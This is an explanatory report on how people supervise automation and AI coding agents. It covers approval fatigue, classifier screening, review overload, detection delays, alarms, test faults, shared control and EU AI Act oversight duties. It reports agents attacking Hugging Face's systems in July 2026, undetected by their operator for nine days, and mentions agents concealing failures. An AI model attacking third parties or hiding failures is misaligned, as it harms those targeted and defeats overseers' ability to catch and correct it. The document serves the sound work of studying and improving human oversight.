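*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) applies Baum and Laux's distinction between being in the loop and being on the loop. On this view, a person who must approve every output is part of the process, and provides no oversight if they routinely approve everything. Its value depends on how often the person refuses steps that should be refused, even though approval looks like the strictest of the three methods because nothing happens without it.

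### Approval fatigue

An agent that needs permission for every command may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day. Approval fatigue occurs when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests.

A 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because an attentive user would approve the same share if 97 commands in every 100 were harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands, but people also have more preferences about a plan than about a routine command.

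An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Each tester did coding work in a test environment, and partway through the session the research firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour the firm was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

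Anthropic also ran the commands through a classifier, a program that screens each action the agent is about to take. It blocked 937 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their check to the classifier would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its own product. The comparison leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked nearly everything would look excellent. Only about 10 per cent of one customer's sessions included a block, which suggests that this classifier does not block nearly everything. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent resembles a vigilance decrement, but it may also have occurred because testers who clicked through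 requests quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth.

Some users turn off some or all permission requests. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off. An organisation that requires approval of every step may therefore end up at level 9 or 10 in practice without planning to.

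In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default on several of its subscription plans. The agent proceeds unless the classifier blocks an action, and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The change removes a check that rarely worked, but it also leaves the user supervising a system with rarer faults. She will therefore need stronger evidence before she intervenes, by the same reasoning as in the signal detection example.

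### Do experienced users intervene more selectively?

The best case for optimism about supervision comes from long-time users of agents. Anthropic's usage study measured how often people let Claude Code run without manual approval and how often they interrupted it. It counted interruptions per turn. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

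| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approved actions less often and interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something needs redirecting. It argues that oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

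This is a serious argument, and it fits Moray and Inagaki's point that even a good supervisor cannot look at everything. An engineer supervises better by ignoring 50 harmless file searches and then stopping the agent from editing the meter's records than by approving all 51 actions without reading them.

However, the rise in interruptions does not show that experienced users behave this way, because the study did not measure how many turns needed interrupting. Suppose a beginner's agent goes wrong in eight of 100 turns and she stops five of them. A year later she gives the agent harder work, and it goes wrong in 20 of 100 turns, of which she stops nine. Her interruption rate has risen from 5 to 9 per cent, but she now catches only 45 per cent of the faulty turns, down from 63 per cent.

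Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, that the product's default settings steer beginners towards approval, and that people can test software more easily than most other work. The experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent hard to supervise may have given up long before reaching 750 sessions.

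Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. More experienced customers, however, interrupted the agent at a higher rate than less experienced ones. Either pattern is compatible with good supervision, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of its quality.

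OpenAI found that, over a recent six-month period, more than half of its researchers' successful agent tasks that would have taken a person an estimated 4–8 hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The finding shows that agents still often needed human steering to complete long tasks, but it also does not show how many errors the researchers missed, since a task with an undetected error could count as a success.

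Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, add that a person can intervene without understanding the agent's work. Reading the code and finding a mistake counts as an intervention, but so does seeing an error message and telling the agent to try again. A researcher who only reacts to error messages will miss any fault that doesn't produce one.

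Agents can reduce the burden by asking for help. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But like the driverless taxis that call a remote worker, an agent asks only about difficulties it has detected. The agent that renamed its chat account did not ask for help because it had not detected a problem.

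Companies that deploy agents in their own operations seem to keep them under closer control. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed practitioners and analysed 86 systems that were in use or on trial. According to Anthropic's summary, the survey found that such agents tend to be simple and supervised by people. The researchers recruited respondents through AI events, an online course and social networks between July and October 2025, so the sample may not be typical, and practice may have changed since. Short, simple runs let a supervisor check the work often, but they also reduce the benefit of using an agent.

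### When output outruns review

Software developers have long submitted their changes in batches, called pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year.

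They reached that target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90 per cent of them to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and their main estimate is that AI increased it 1.46-fold. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

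The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Applied to the growth in volume, these percentages give the following rough totals:

| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
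| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

The reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, so the falling percentages don't mean they had stopped trying. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Reviewers approved most of the extra pull requests without comment or didn't review them, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

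Quality did not obviously fall when people reviewed less. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated reviewers may have caught the problems people would have caught, or the earlier human reviews may not have been catching much. Less scrutiny could also have kept the number of reversals low, since someone has to notice a defect before undoing the change. He and colleagues treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and note that their measures miss defects and maintenance problems.

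Reviewing an AI's work afterwards can also be dull. Faas and colleagues studied eight university tutors for three months as they checked students' conversations with an AI learning assistant, a chatbot rather than an agent, and commented on at least five a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and doubted that their comments made any difference. Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer used the feedback to update the assistant only once. A better interface made the work more interesting but did not remove the doubt. Reviewers have little reason to keep writing comments if they see no result, though eight people are too few to generalise from.

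### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that workload is only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They claim that reviewing an agent's outputs misses some errors and comes too late to prevent irreversible actions, so someone must assess its actions while it runs. This takes sustained attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the subject. People who leave the work to an agent practise all of these less, so they become worse at supervising the longer they do it.

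They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train AI models partly on human reactions, such as whether a user approved the result. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make users even less critical, which makes their approvals an even poorer guide for training.

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from older or different technology:

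| Claim | Main evidence cited | Does it concern agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers take shortcuts | Research on software developers who use coding agents | Yes |
| Agents can conceal failures | Experiments on agents | Yes, but it does not measure overseers |
| Passive monitoring reduces situation awareness | Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment; research on supervisors of unmanned vehicles | No |
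| Skills fade with use | Doctors who used AI in colonoscopy; brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot | No |
| Poor approvals train worse agents | Research on flattering chatbots, extended by argument | Not directly |

Research on agents supports the claim that people supervise them superficially. In one interview study co-written by Passi, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But interviews at one point in time cannot show that these developers were once better at spotting errors. Showing that overseeing agents erodes ability would require measuring the same people over months, or comparing them with similar people who did the work by hand.

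The closest evidence is an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues describe. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library had a weaker understanding and were worse at reading and debugging code. Shen and Tamkin assigned AI use at random, so the experiment is good evidence of cause, and it concerns skills that a supervisor of coding agents needs. But it tested new learning, so it does not show that experts lose what they already know.

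Older research makes it plausible that people who supervise agents will lose some of the skills they need to do it. In Casner's study, airline pilots kept their manual skills but struggled with navigation and diagnosis, the kind of thinking that an agent's supervisor relies on. An engineer who has not written a logging program for two years may well be slower to see what is wrong with one. But developers could lose skill at a quite different rate from pilots, because they move between tasks and may still write some code themselves, while a pilot watches the same few systems for years.

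The results from He's company and from Anthropic's testers don't settle the matter, because both have simpler explanations. The reviewers had twice as much to review, and the testers' refusal rate fell within one session, which is too short for expertise to fade. The cause matters because hiring more reviewers would help with too much work, and a break might help a tired tester, but neither would restore lost knowledge.

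Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise and follow as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but they may still adapt. Anthropic's data show that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, but don't show whether they catch more errors as a result. To find out, a researcher could plant known errors in agents' work and compare how many of them new and experienced users detect.

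### The July 2026 detection timeline

Being able to intervene is of no use until someone notices that intervention is necessary. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, and press coverage give these dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
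| 11–13 July | The attack takes place | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |

The target of the attack announced it four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. *Research acceleration* records that on 20 July, the day of that discovery, OpenAI temporarily shut down the computing service it used for training. Its staff acted quickly once they knew, so nearly all the delay came from detection. One incident can't show how often this happens, especially since an attack that staff stop in its first hour may never become public. But the operator at the pumping station had only 20 minutes, and OpenAI made its discovery a week after the attack had ended.

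## What helps people supervise better?

Supervisors fail for different reasons, so a remedy for one difficulty may do nothing for another. An alarm helps an operator who has not noticed a fault, but not one who has noticed it and cannot work out what is wrong. A clear display of the computer's plan is of little use to a driver with two seconds to respond. Some remedies ease one difficulty but make another worse.

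### Alarms

An alarm gives the supervisor a reason to look. At the pumping station, a simple program could sound a buzzer whenever the inflow exceeded the pumps' capacity but the measured water level stayed the same. The operator would learn about the stuck sensor within a minute or two and have most of her 20 minutes left.

The designer has to decide how much evidence should trigger the buzzer. Because real faults are rare, if an alarm is sensitive enough to catch nearly all of them, most of its alarms will be false. If the buzzer sounds falsely once a month and the sensor sticks once every two years, 24 of every 25 alarms are false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* cites air traffic control systems for detecting conflicting flight paths, in which well over half of the alarms may be false.

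Compliance with an alarm means acting when it sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, so the operator may delay checking the 25th buzzer. But a sensitive alarm seldom misses a fault, so she can do other work while it is silent. Raising the threshold would increase compliance by reducing false alarms, but the alarm would miss more faults, so she could rely on it less. Showing the two conflicting readings beside the buzzer would help more, because she could check each alarm in seconds.

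Relying on an alarm becomes dangerous when the alarm fails. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but half the students saw it work perfectly throughout training. In the test session, the aid caught nine faults in a row and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had not seen it fail in training, 80 per cent also missed that fault.

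### Inserted test faults

When the aid missed another fault later in the session, only 22 per cent of the same group overlooked it. They had evidently learned more from one failure than from the warning. An employer can provide this experience without waiting for a real failure by inserting harmless test faults and telling supervisors afterwards whether they caught them. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. The pumping station could occasionally show its operator a false steady level while the computer continued to use the true one.

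Test faults also make it reasonable for a supervisor to act on weaker evidence, because faults, whether real or test, become more common. In the signal detection example, one event in 10,000 was a fault. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold catches about 88 per cent of faults and produces false alarms on 0.73 per cent of normal events. If test faults raise the rate to one event in 1,000, and the supervisor treats missing a test as seriously as missing a real fault, her best threshold catches 96 per cent of faults but produces false alarms on 3.56 per cent of normal events.

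For every million events, she catches about nine more real faults but raises about 28,000 more false alarms. In the example, nine misses are only as bad as 9,000 false alarms, so she does worse overall. Test faults therefore make sense for supervisors who check too little or demand too much evidence, but they can make a well-calibrated supervisor worse.

Test faults can also be used to estimate how often an operator detects real ones. If she catches 30 of 50 test faults, her detection rate is probably between about 46 and 74 per cent, provided the tests resemble real faults. Accident reports can't provide such an estimate. The main danger is that she will dismiss a real fault as another test, so she has to treat every fault as real until someone tells her otherwise.

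### Monitoring the driver's attention

A car can also check whether the driver supervising it is paying attention. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019), Cabrall and colleagues compared how carmakers did this around 2017. Most systems relied on signs from the steering wheel, such as whether the driver was touching or turning it. Only General Motors used a camera that faced the driver.

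Tesla's system had the most stages. It began with a message to hold the wheel. If the driver did not respond, the edge of the display started to flash after two seconds, and the car beeped after 15 seconds and again after 25. After 30 seconds the system disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive and gradually slowed the car, and after 37 seconds it switched on the hazard lights. A car at 30 metres a second travels 900 metres before automatic steering is disabled. This sequence could help a driver who has fallen asleep on an empty road, but not one who has five seconds to avoid a stationary lorry. A driver can also keep a hand on the wheel while reading her phone.

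Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed at SAE level 2, became the largest field test of attention monitoring. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation in August 2021 after cars using Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering on roads other than motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

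NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a part. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, so many of these drivers probably had time to respond but were not looking. When it closed the investigation, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because updated cars had also crashed. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

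Crashes after the update prove that it did not eliminate the problem, but counting them can't show whether it reduced the crash rate. To calculate that, NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update, and on what kinds of road. More warnings could also make people hold the wheel more often without watching the road any better.

A camera measures attention more directly than a steering sensor, although airline pilots in the eye-tracking study sometimes looked at an indicator without understanding what it meant. The car also needs to respond sensibly when it detects inattention. In the simulator experiment by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, drivers controlled the car better when the automation handed over at fixed intervals than when it handed over because they had looked away for too long. Someone who has just been looking elsewhere is poorly prepared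 to steer, so the car should try to regain the driver's attention or slow down before handing over control.

### Showing the plan, the reasons and the uncertainty

A supervisor who is paying attention may still not understand what the automation is doing. Designers can show its plan, the reasons for it, the expected result and how uncertain that result is. The pumping station's display might read: "One pump running. Level steady at 2.0 metres. Expected level in ten minutes: 2.0 metres. Low confidence: inflow exceeds pump capacity." The last line would alert the operator to the stuck sensor, but the computer could only produce it by comparing the sensor with a separate inflow meter. Without that meter, the display would show the wrong level and forecast with high confidence.

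In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested whether people supervise a software agent better when it shows them more information about its recommendations. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the agent recommended a main plan and an alternative. The display showed the plans alone, the plans with the agent's reasoning, or the plans with its reasoning, the expected outcomes and the uncertainty. Participants made better choices when the display showed more of this information, with no measurable increase in workload or response time.

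Participants also trusted the agent more, which could have been harmful because its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions. Since their choices improved too, the extra information seems to have helped them judge when the agent was wrong. However, errors were so common that participants had good reason to study the explanations. A level 9 supervisor whose system errs once in 10,000 decisions has much less reason to, and she would have to read the display without being asked to choose a plan.

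Extra information can also compete for attention. In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002), 40 students directed simulated aircraft while watching a gauge. Students given a display that analysed the traffic noticed fewer changes on the gauge than students whose computer gathered the information or carried out the actions. The researchers suggest the display held the students' attention as they tried to work out the best strategy.

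People can get some information from how a system behaves, without looking at a screen. In a driving experiment that Cabrall and colleagues describe, an automated car kept closer to the centre of its lane when it was more capable and wandered more when it was less capable. Drivers adjusted their trust to match, and they could feel the car's limits while watching the road. A designer would have to keep the wandering small enough to be safe.

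### An interface for people who review AI

Reviewing finished work needs a different kind of interface, because the reviewer may face hundreds of routine conversations and no emergency. Faas and colleagues spent three months following tutors who checked an AI assistant used by 159 students. The researchers sat in on 12 weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. They then made six changes to the interface, and the tutors used the revised version for the last few weeks.

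The changes were meant to make the work more interesting, help tutors better understand their role and its effects, give them more control over the work, connect them more with other people, and improve their workload. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the task more interesting. Another feature let them share work with fellow tutors, and they liked the sense of community so much that they wanted to extend it to the students.

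The tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, which the new interface could not fix because the lecturer wanted to judge the comments' quality before relying on them. Faas and colleagues treat this as a problem with the oversight arrangement itself. An organisation could address it by acting on comments promptly and telling reviewers what changed.

The study measured how tutors experienced the work but not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. Interesting work may keep reviewers attentive, but a filter could also steer them towards unusual conversations and away from the dull ones that contain most of the errors. An employer could check for this by giving reviewers a random sample as well as the conversations they choose.

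### Handing the task back at intervals

Adaptive automation can keep a supervisor involved in a task by handing it back to them from time to time. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping a person's workload within a suitable range.

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) provides the clearest test of whether temporarily returning a task to manual control improves later monitoring. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel for three 30-minute sessions while a computer monitored the engines. During the first 40 minutes, they seldom noticed when the computer missed a fault. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over, and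 in a comparison group, no one did. After the computer resumed the task, the first two groups detected significantly more of its failures than before.

Better monitoring is worth ten minutes of manual work, but the experiment followed people for less than an hour afterwards, so it can't show how often an operator would need to take over during months of night shifts. The manual work also has to come at a safe time, which would rule out a storm at the pumping station.

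Switching control very often is tiring. In a 1995 experiment that Cabrall and colleagues summarise, control switched every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles, but they had to work harder and prioritised one part of the task.

Which part of the work the computer takes over also matters. In the 2002 study, Kaber and colleagues automated one of four stages at a time: gathering information, analysing it, deciding or acting. The computer took over that stage when a student's gauge-watching got worse and returned it when the gauge-watching improved. Students whose computer took over the acting stage adapted best. In the second trial, they also did better during their manual periods than students who had worked manually throughout.

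The switching rule failed when the computer helped with analysis. The rule relied on automation freeing students' attention for the gauge, but in that condition they watched the gauge less well with automation than without it. Once the computer had taken over, they were therefore unlikely to do well enough to get the task back. A system that returns work based on the supervisor's performance needs testing for loops like this. The comparison between stages is tentative because each group had only eight students.

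These results offer limited support for adaptive automation at level 9. The students coped best when they kept making the decisions and handed over only the actions, whereas a level 9 computer both decides and acts. A supervisor who takes back the decisions for ten minutes may find the change harder than the students did.

### Training with real failures

In the life-support experiment, half the students trained with an aid that failed to raise an alarm for two of ten faults. After each 20-minute unit, the researchers told them which faults they had missed. These students later made 19 checks a minute during quiet periods, compared with 14 for those who had only received a warning.

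| Error in the test session | Warned only | Warned and trained with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The training worked very well for the failure that students had practised. It did not help them catch wrong diagnoses, which about three-quarters of each group followed. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse. People who encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not check the system more when the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of a machine is unreliable and continue to trust the rest.

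A training programme has to include a failure of each important function. For a pumping station, that means at least a stuck sensor, a silent alarm and a bad recommendation. Such a programme is much harder to design for people who supervise an AI agent, because there is no similar list of known faults.

Training may also fail to change how people weigh the evidence they find. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to disprove it, so more checking would not have helped them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic than the table might suggest. It found that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The life-support results are compatible with this, since ordinary practice with a faultless aid left students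 complacent, while practice with failures helped in one respect. The test took place on the same day as the training, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

### Leaving the final decision to the person

A designer can keep a supervisor involved by automating everything except the final choice. This puts the system below level 9, because it cannot act until the person decides.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) compared full and partial automation with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to follow a flight path, watch lights and gauges, and deal with ground targets. Under full automation, the computer found, identified and fired at each target, while under partial automation it left the firing decision to the pilot.

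Under partial automation, when pilots had to make the firing decision, they responded to changes on the lights and gauges in an average of 3.28 seconds, compared with 3.81 seconds under full automation. But they followed the flight path less accurately. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly. The flight-path results call for some caution, because the paper's printed averages for manual and automated trials contradict its statement that automation improved accuracy.

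The experiment does not show that a human decision prevents wrongful firing. The computer chose the wrong weapon once in each automated trial, and the pilots noticed almost every time under both arrangements. They had six targets in six minutes and knew that the researchers would question them. Over a long day of correct recommendations, pilots could start approving by reflex, as did many of the testers who approved a dangerous command from a coding agent. Giving a person the final decision keeps them involved only if they have the time, information and motivation to make it.

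### Shared or traded control?

The remedies so far involve taking turns or dividing a task into parts. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished trading control, where a person and a computer work on the same task at different times, from sharing control, where they work on it simultaneously. A level 9 system trades control. In a car with haptic shared control, the driver keeps steering while a motor gently pushes the wheel towards the computer's target path. The driver can yield to this force or resist it without switching the system off.

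De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, set out a debate they had held in front of students for about ten years. Abbink favours shared control as long as drivers are responsible for handling the automation's failures. He argues that drivers who feel what the automation is doing will notice its mistakes, keep their skills and better understand its limits. Pilots can trade control with automation because they are professionals with strict procedures and usually have more time than drivers.

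In one simulator experiment, the automation failed without alerting the driver just before a bend. Drivers who shared control with it stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over the steering left the road. Shared control avoids the problem of having to take back the steering in such a case, because the driver is already steering.

De Winter replies that this failure was timed about as badly as possible and that such cases are rare. He finds that shared control has little benefit in ordinary driving. On a narrow road, drivers strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering by hand and 7.4 centimetres with shared control. But they also drove faster with shared control, at 113.3 kilometres an hour instead of 105.7. A car at the higher speed has about 15 per cent more energy in a crash, which could easily outweigh the 1.3-centimetre improvement in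 steering.

Shared control can also cause conflicts. If the car starts to change lanes when the driver wants to stay, they push the wheel in opposite directions, and an annoyed driver may switch the system off. When both steer the same way, the force may be too weak to feel, so the driver may not know whether the system is on. De Winter adds that people who learn a movement with physical guidance often learn it less well, which casts doubt on the claim that shared control preserves skill.

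De Winter's strongest argument is about emergencies. In another simulator experiment, the automation steered round a pedestrian, either alone or together with the driver. De Winter used the results to estimate what would happen if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1 per cent.

| Who steers | Expected collisions in 1,000 emergencies |
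|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, weak guidance | 228 |

The driver did more harm than good here because she was slower and less accurate than the computer. But the estimate depends on the assumed 99 per cent and covers only real emergencies. Ordinary driving contains far more moments when a car might swerve round something that isn't there, and a driver who resists the wheel could then prevent a crash.

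Petermeijer, the third author, thinks each side has chosen evidence that suits its case. There is little evidence that sharing control keeps people mentally engaged over long periods, and a driver could have her hands on the wheel while thinking about something else. In his test-track study, both arrangements steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers preferred shared control, although they had to push against the wheel to correct the steering.

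He concludes that the better choice depends on the surroundings. On a simple road, a capable car can warn the driver early, so trading control works well. In complicated traffic, nobody knows in advance how much time the driver will have, so she should either share control or keep her hands near the wheel. In the busiest city streets, even shared control may have to switch off. De Winter and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and few studies have compared the two arrangements using the same automation.

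Abbink and De Winter disagree partly about who will be responsible for a failure. Both regard full autonomy as a desirable goal, and Abbink accepts traded control once a car is reliable enough for its manufacturer to take responsibility. Until then, Abbink's argument is strong for situations that a driver can handle better than the car, while De Winter's is strong for situations that end before a person could help.

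### Which remedies have researchers favoured?

Cabrall and colleagues looked for patterns in what researchers recommend for keeping people engaged in supervisory control. They took the first 50 results from each of two Google Scholar searches on the topic and kept 34 studies. Three raters then sorted the recommendations into six groups, and could assign a study to more than one group.

| Approach | Share of studies |
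|---|---|
| Support the person's understanding, for example with better displays | About 70% or more |
| Use cues from the task and its surroundings | About 70% or more |
| Automate less, or for shorter periods | About 50% |
| Train, select or reward supervisors | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels, including by sharing control | Under about 20% |
| Avoid giving people the role | Under about 5% |

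The shares measure how often researchers recommended each approach, not how well it worked. Only two of the 34 studies concerned cars. The three raters, all co-authors, chose the same main group for only six studies, although at least two agreed on 27. The searches were also less likely to find studies in the last group, because someone who thinks people should not supervise automation is unlikely to write about keeping them engaged in it.

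Even allowing for that, the recommendations are noticeably unbalanced, as most try to make people better at a job that psychologists have known since Mackworth's clock test suits them poorly. One neglected idea is to make a car feel less capable than it is so that its driver takes more care. Cabrall and colleagues acknowledge that this may amount to deception, and carmakers would hardly welcome it. A more serious option is to avoid the supervisory role. Cabrall and colleagues report that Ford and Waymo had chosen to skip cars that need constant supervision, and one group of researchers has suggested that a person should either drive or have no part in driving.

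### When there is too little time

Better displays and training can't help a supervisor who has less time than the fastest possible response takes. The designer has to give the supervisor more time, make late intervention useful, or remove the need to intervene.

The simplest way to give a driver more time to respond is to slow down. In the stationary lorry example, the driver who had glanced away needed 6.5 seconds but had only five at 30 metres a second. At 20 metres a second, the same 150 metres gives her 7.5 seconds, a second more than she needs. However, a ten-kilometre journey then takes 8 minutes and 20 seconds instead of about five and a half minutes. Mercedes-Benz made a similar trade with its SAE level 3 system, which at its introduction worked only on certain motorway sections at up to 60 kilometres an hour. At that speed, it could give the driver ten seconds' notice before she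 had to take over.

A plant can give its operator more time by keeping some capacity in reserve. If the pumping station held its water at 1.4 metres instead of 2.0, a stuck sensor would leave the operator 30 minutes instead of 20. The pumps would use more electricity because they would lift the water a little further.

If an action is reversible, the supervisor can intervene afterwards and still prevent most of the harm. A coding agent can work on a copy of the inflow meter's logging program and keep every earlier version, so that the engineer can restore the original the next morning. Undoing a mistake doesn't remove its cause, though, so the agent may repeat it. The engineer also can't recall invented readings that someone has already used to plan flood defences. Designers could therefore let agents take reversible steps freely and delay irreversible ones, such as deleting the only copy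 of a file, although the delay helps only if someone reviews the action during it.

If a machine can reach a safe fallback state by itself, the supervisor can decide what to do next without a deadline. For a car, this state may be a controlled stop. For a coding agent, it may be a pause with no access to its tools. Automatic emergency braking is a narrow version that acts when a collision may be less than a second away. Abbink points out that it creates little complacency, because drivers don't hold down the accelerator and trust the brakes to stop the car. Volvo's version would probably have prevented the Tempe crash or made it less severe if Uber had not switched it off.

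A fallback such as stopping the car is safe only in some situations. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars stopped when they were unsure, and some blocked emergency services. A fallback must also work when the main system has failed, so it needs its own source of information and should not wait for a remote worker who may be helping 40 other cars.

At the pumping station, a separate controller could start both spare pumps and open the gate to the storage basin whenever the inflow meter and the level sensor disagreed. If it did this needlessly twice a year, at €500 a time, and prevented one €200,000 flood every 11 years, it would cost €1,000 a year and save about €18,000. The controller would need a way to stop the pumps before they ran dry. The operator would still have to find the stuck sensor, but the pump hall would not flood even if she took an hour to notice it.

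## What do laws require of the human supervisor?

Laws that rely on a human supervisor mostly specify what the person must have, such as information, training, authority and a way to stop the system. They are much vaguer about whether the person will notice a fault and have time to act on it. The EU's AI Act, US military policy, United Nations vehicle regulations and a British law on self-driving cars divide the work and the blame differently.

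### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those companies use to screen job applicants. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act as amended in July 2026, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system "in a safe state".

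These design duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

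If the pumping station's computer were a high-risk AI system, its provider would have to give the operator a display she could interpret and a safe way to stop the computer, and her employer would have to train her and give her the authority to stop it. Neither article specifies how often she should check the inflow meter, how many stations she may watch or what share of faults she must catch. Her abilities as overseer need only be "appropriate and proportionate", and her employer may organise its own staff. An employer that gave her 30 stations could claim to comply, although a regulator could reply that nobody can effectively oversee that many during a storm.

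Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may achieve little. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions do not prevent the bias, so an operator who knows about it can still trust a stuck sensor.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing people's faces at a distance. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. When two people oversee a system, each can leave the work to the other. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, found a risk of this kind when they mapped the oversight of a hiring system with two overseers. Separate confirmation should reduce the risk, as long as neither person sees the other's answer first.

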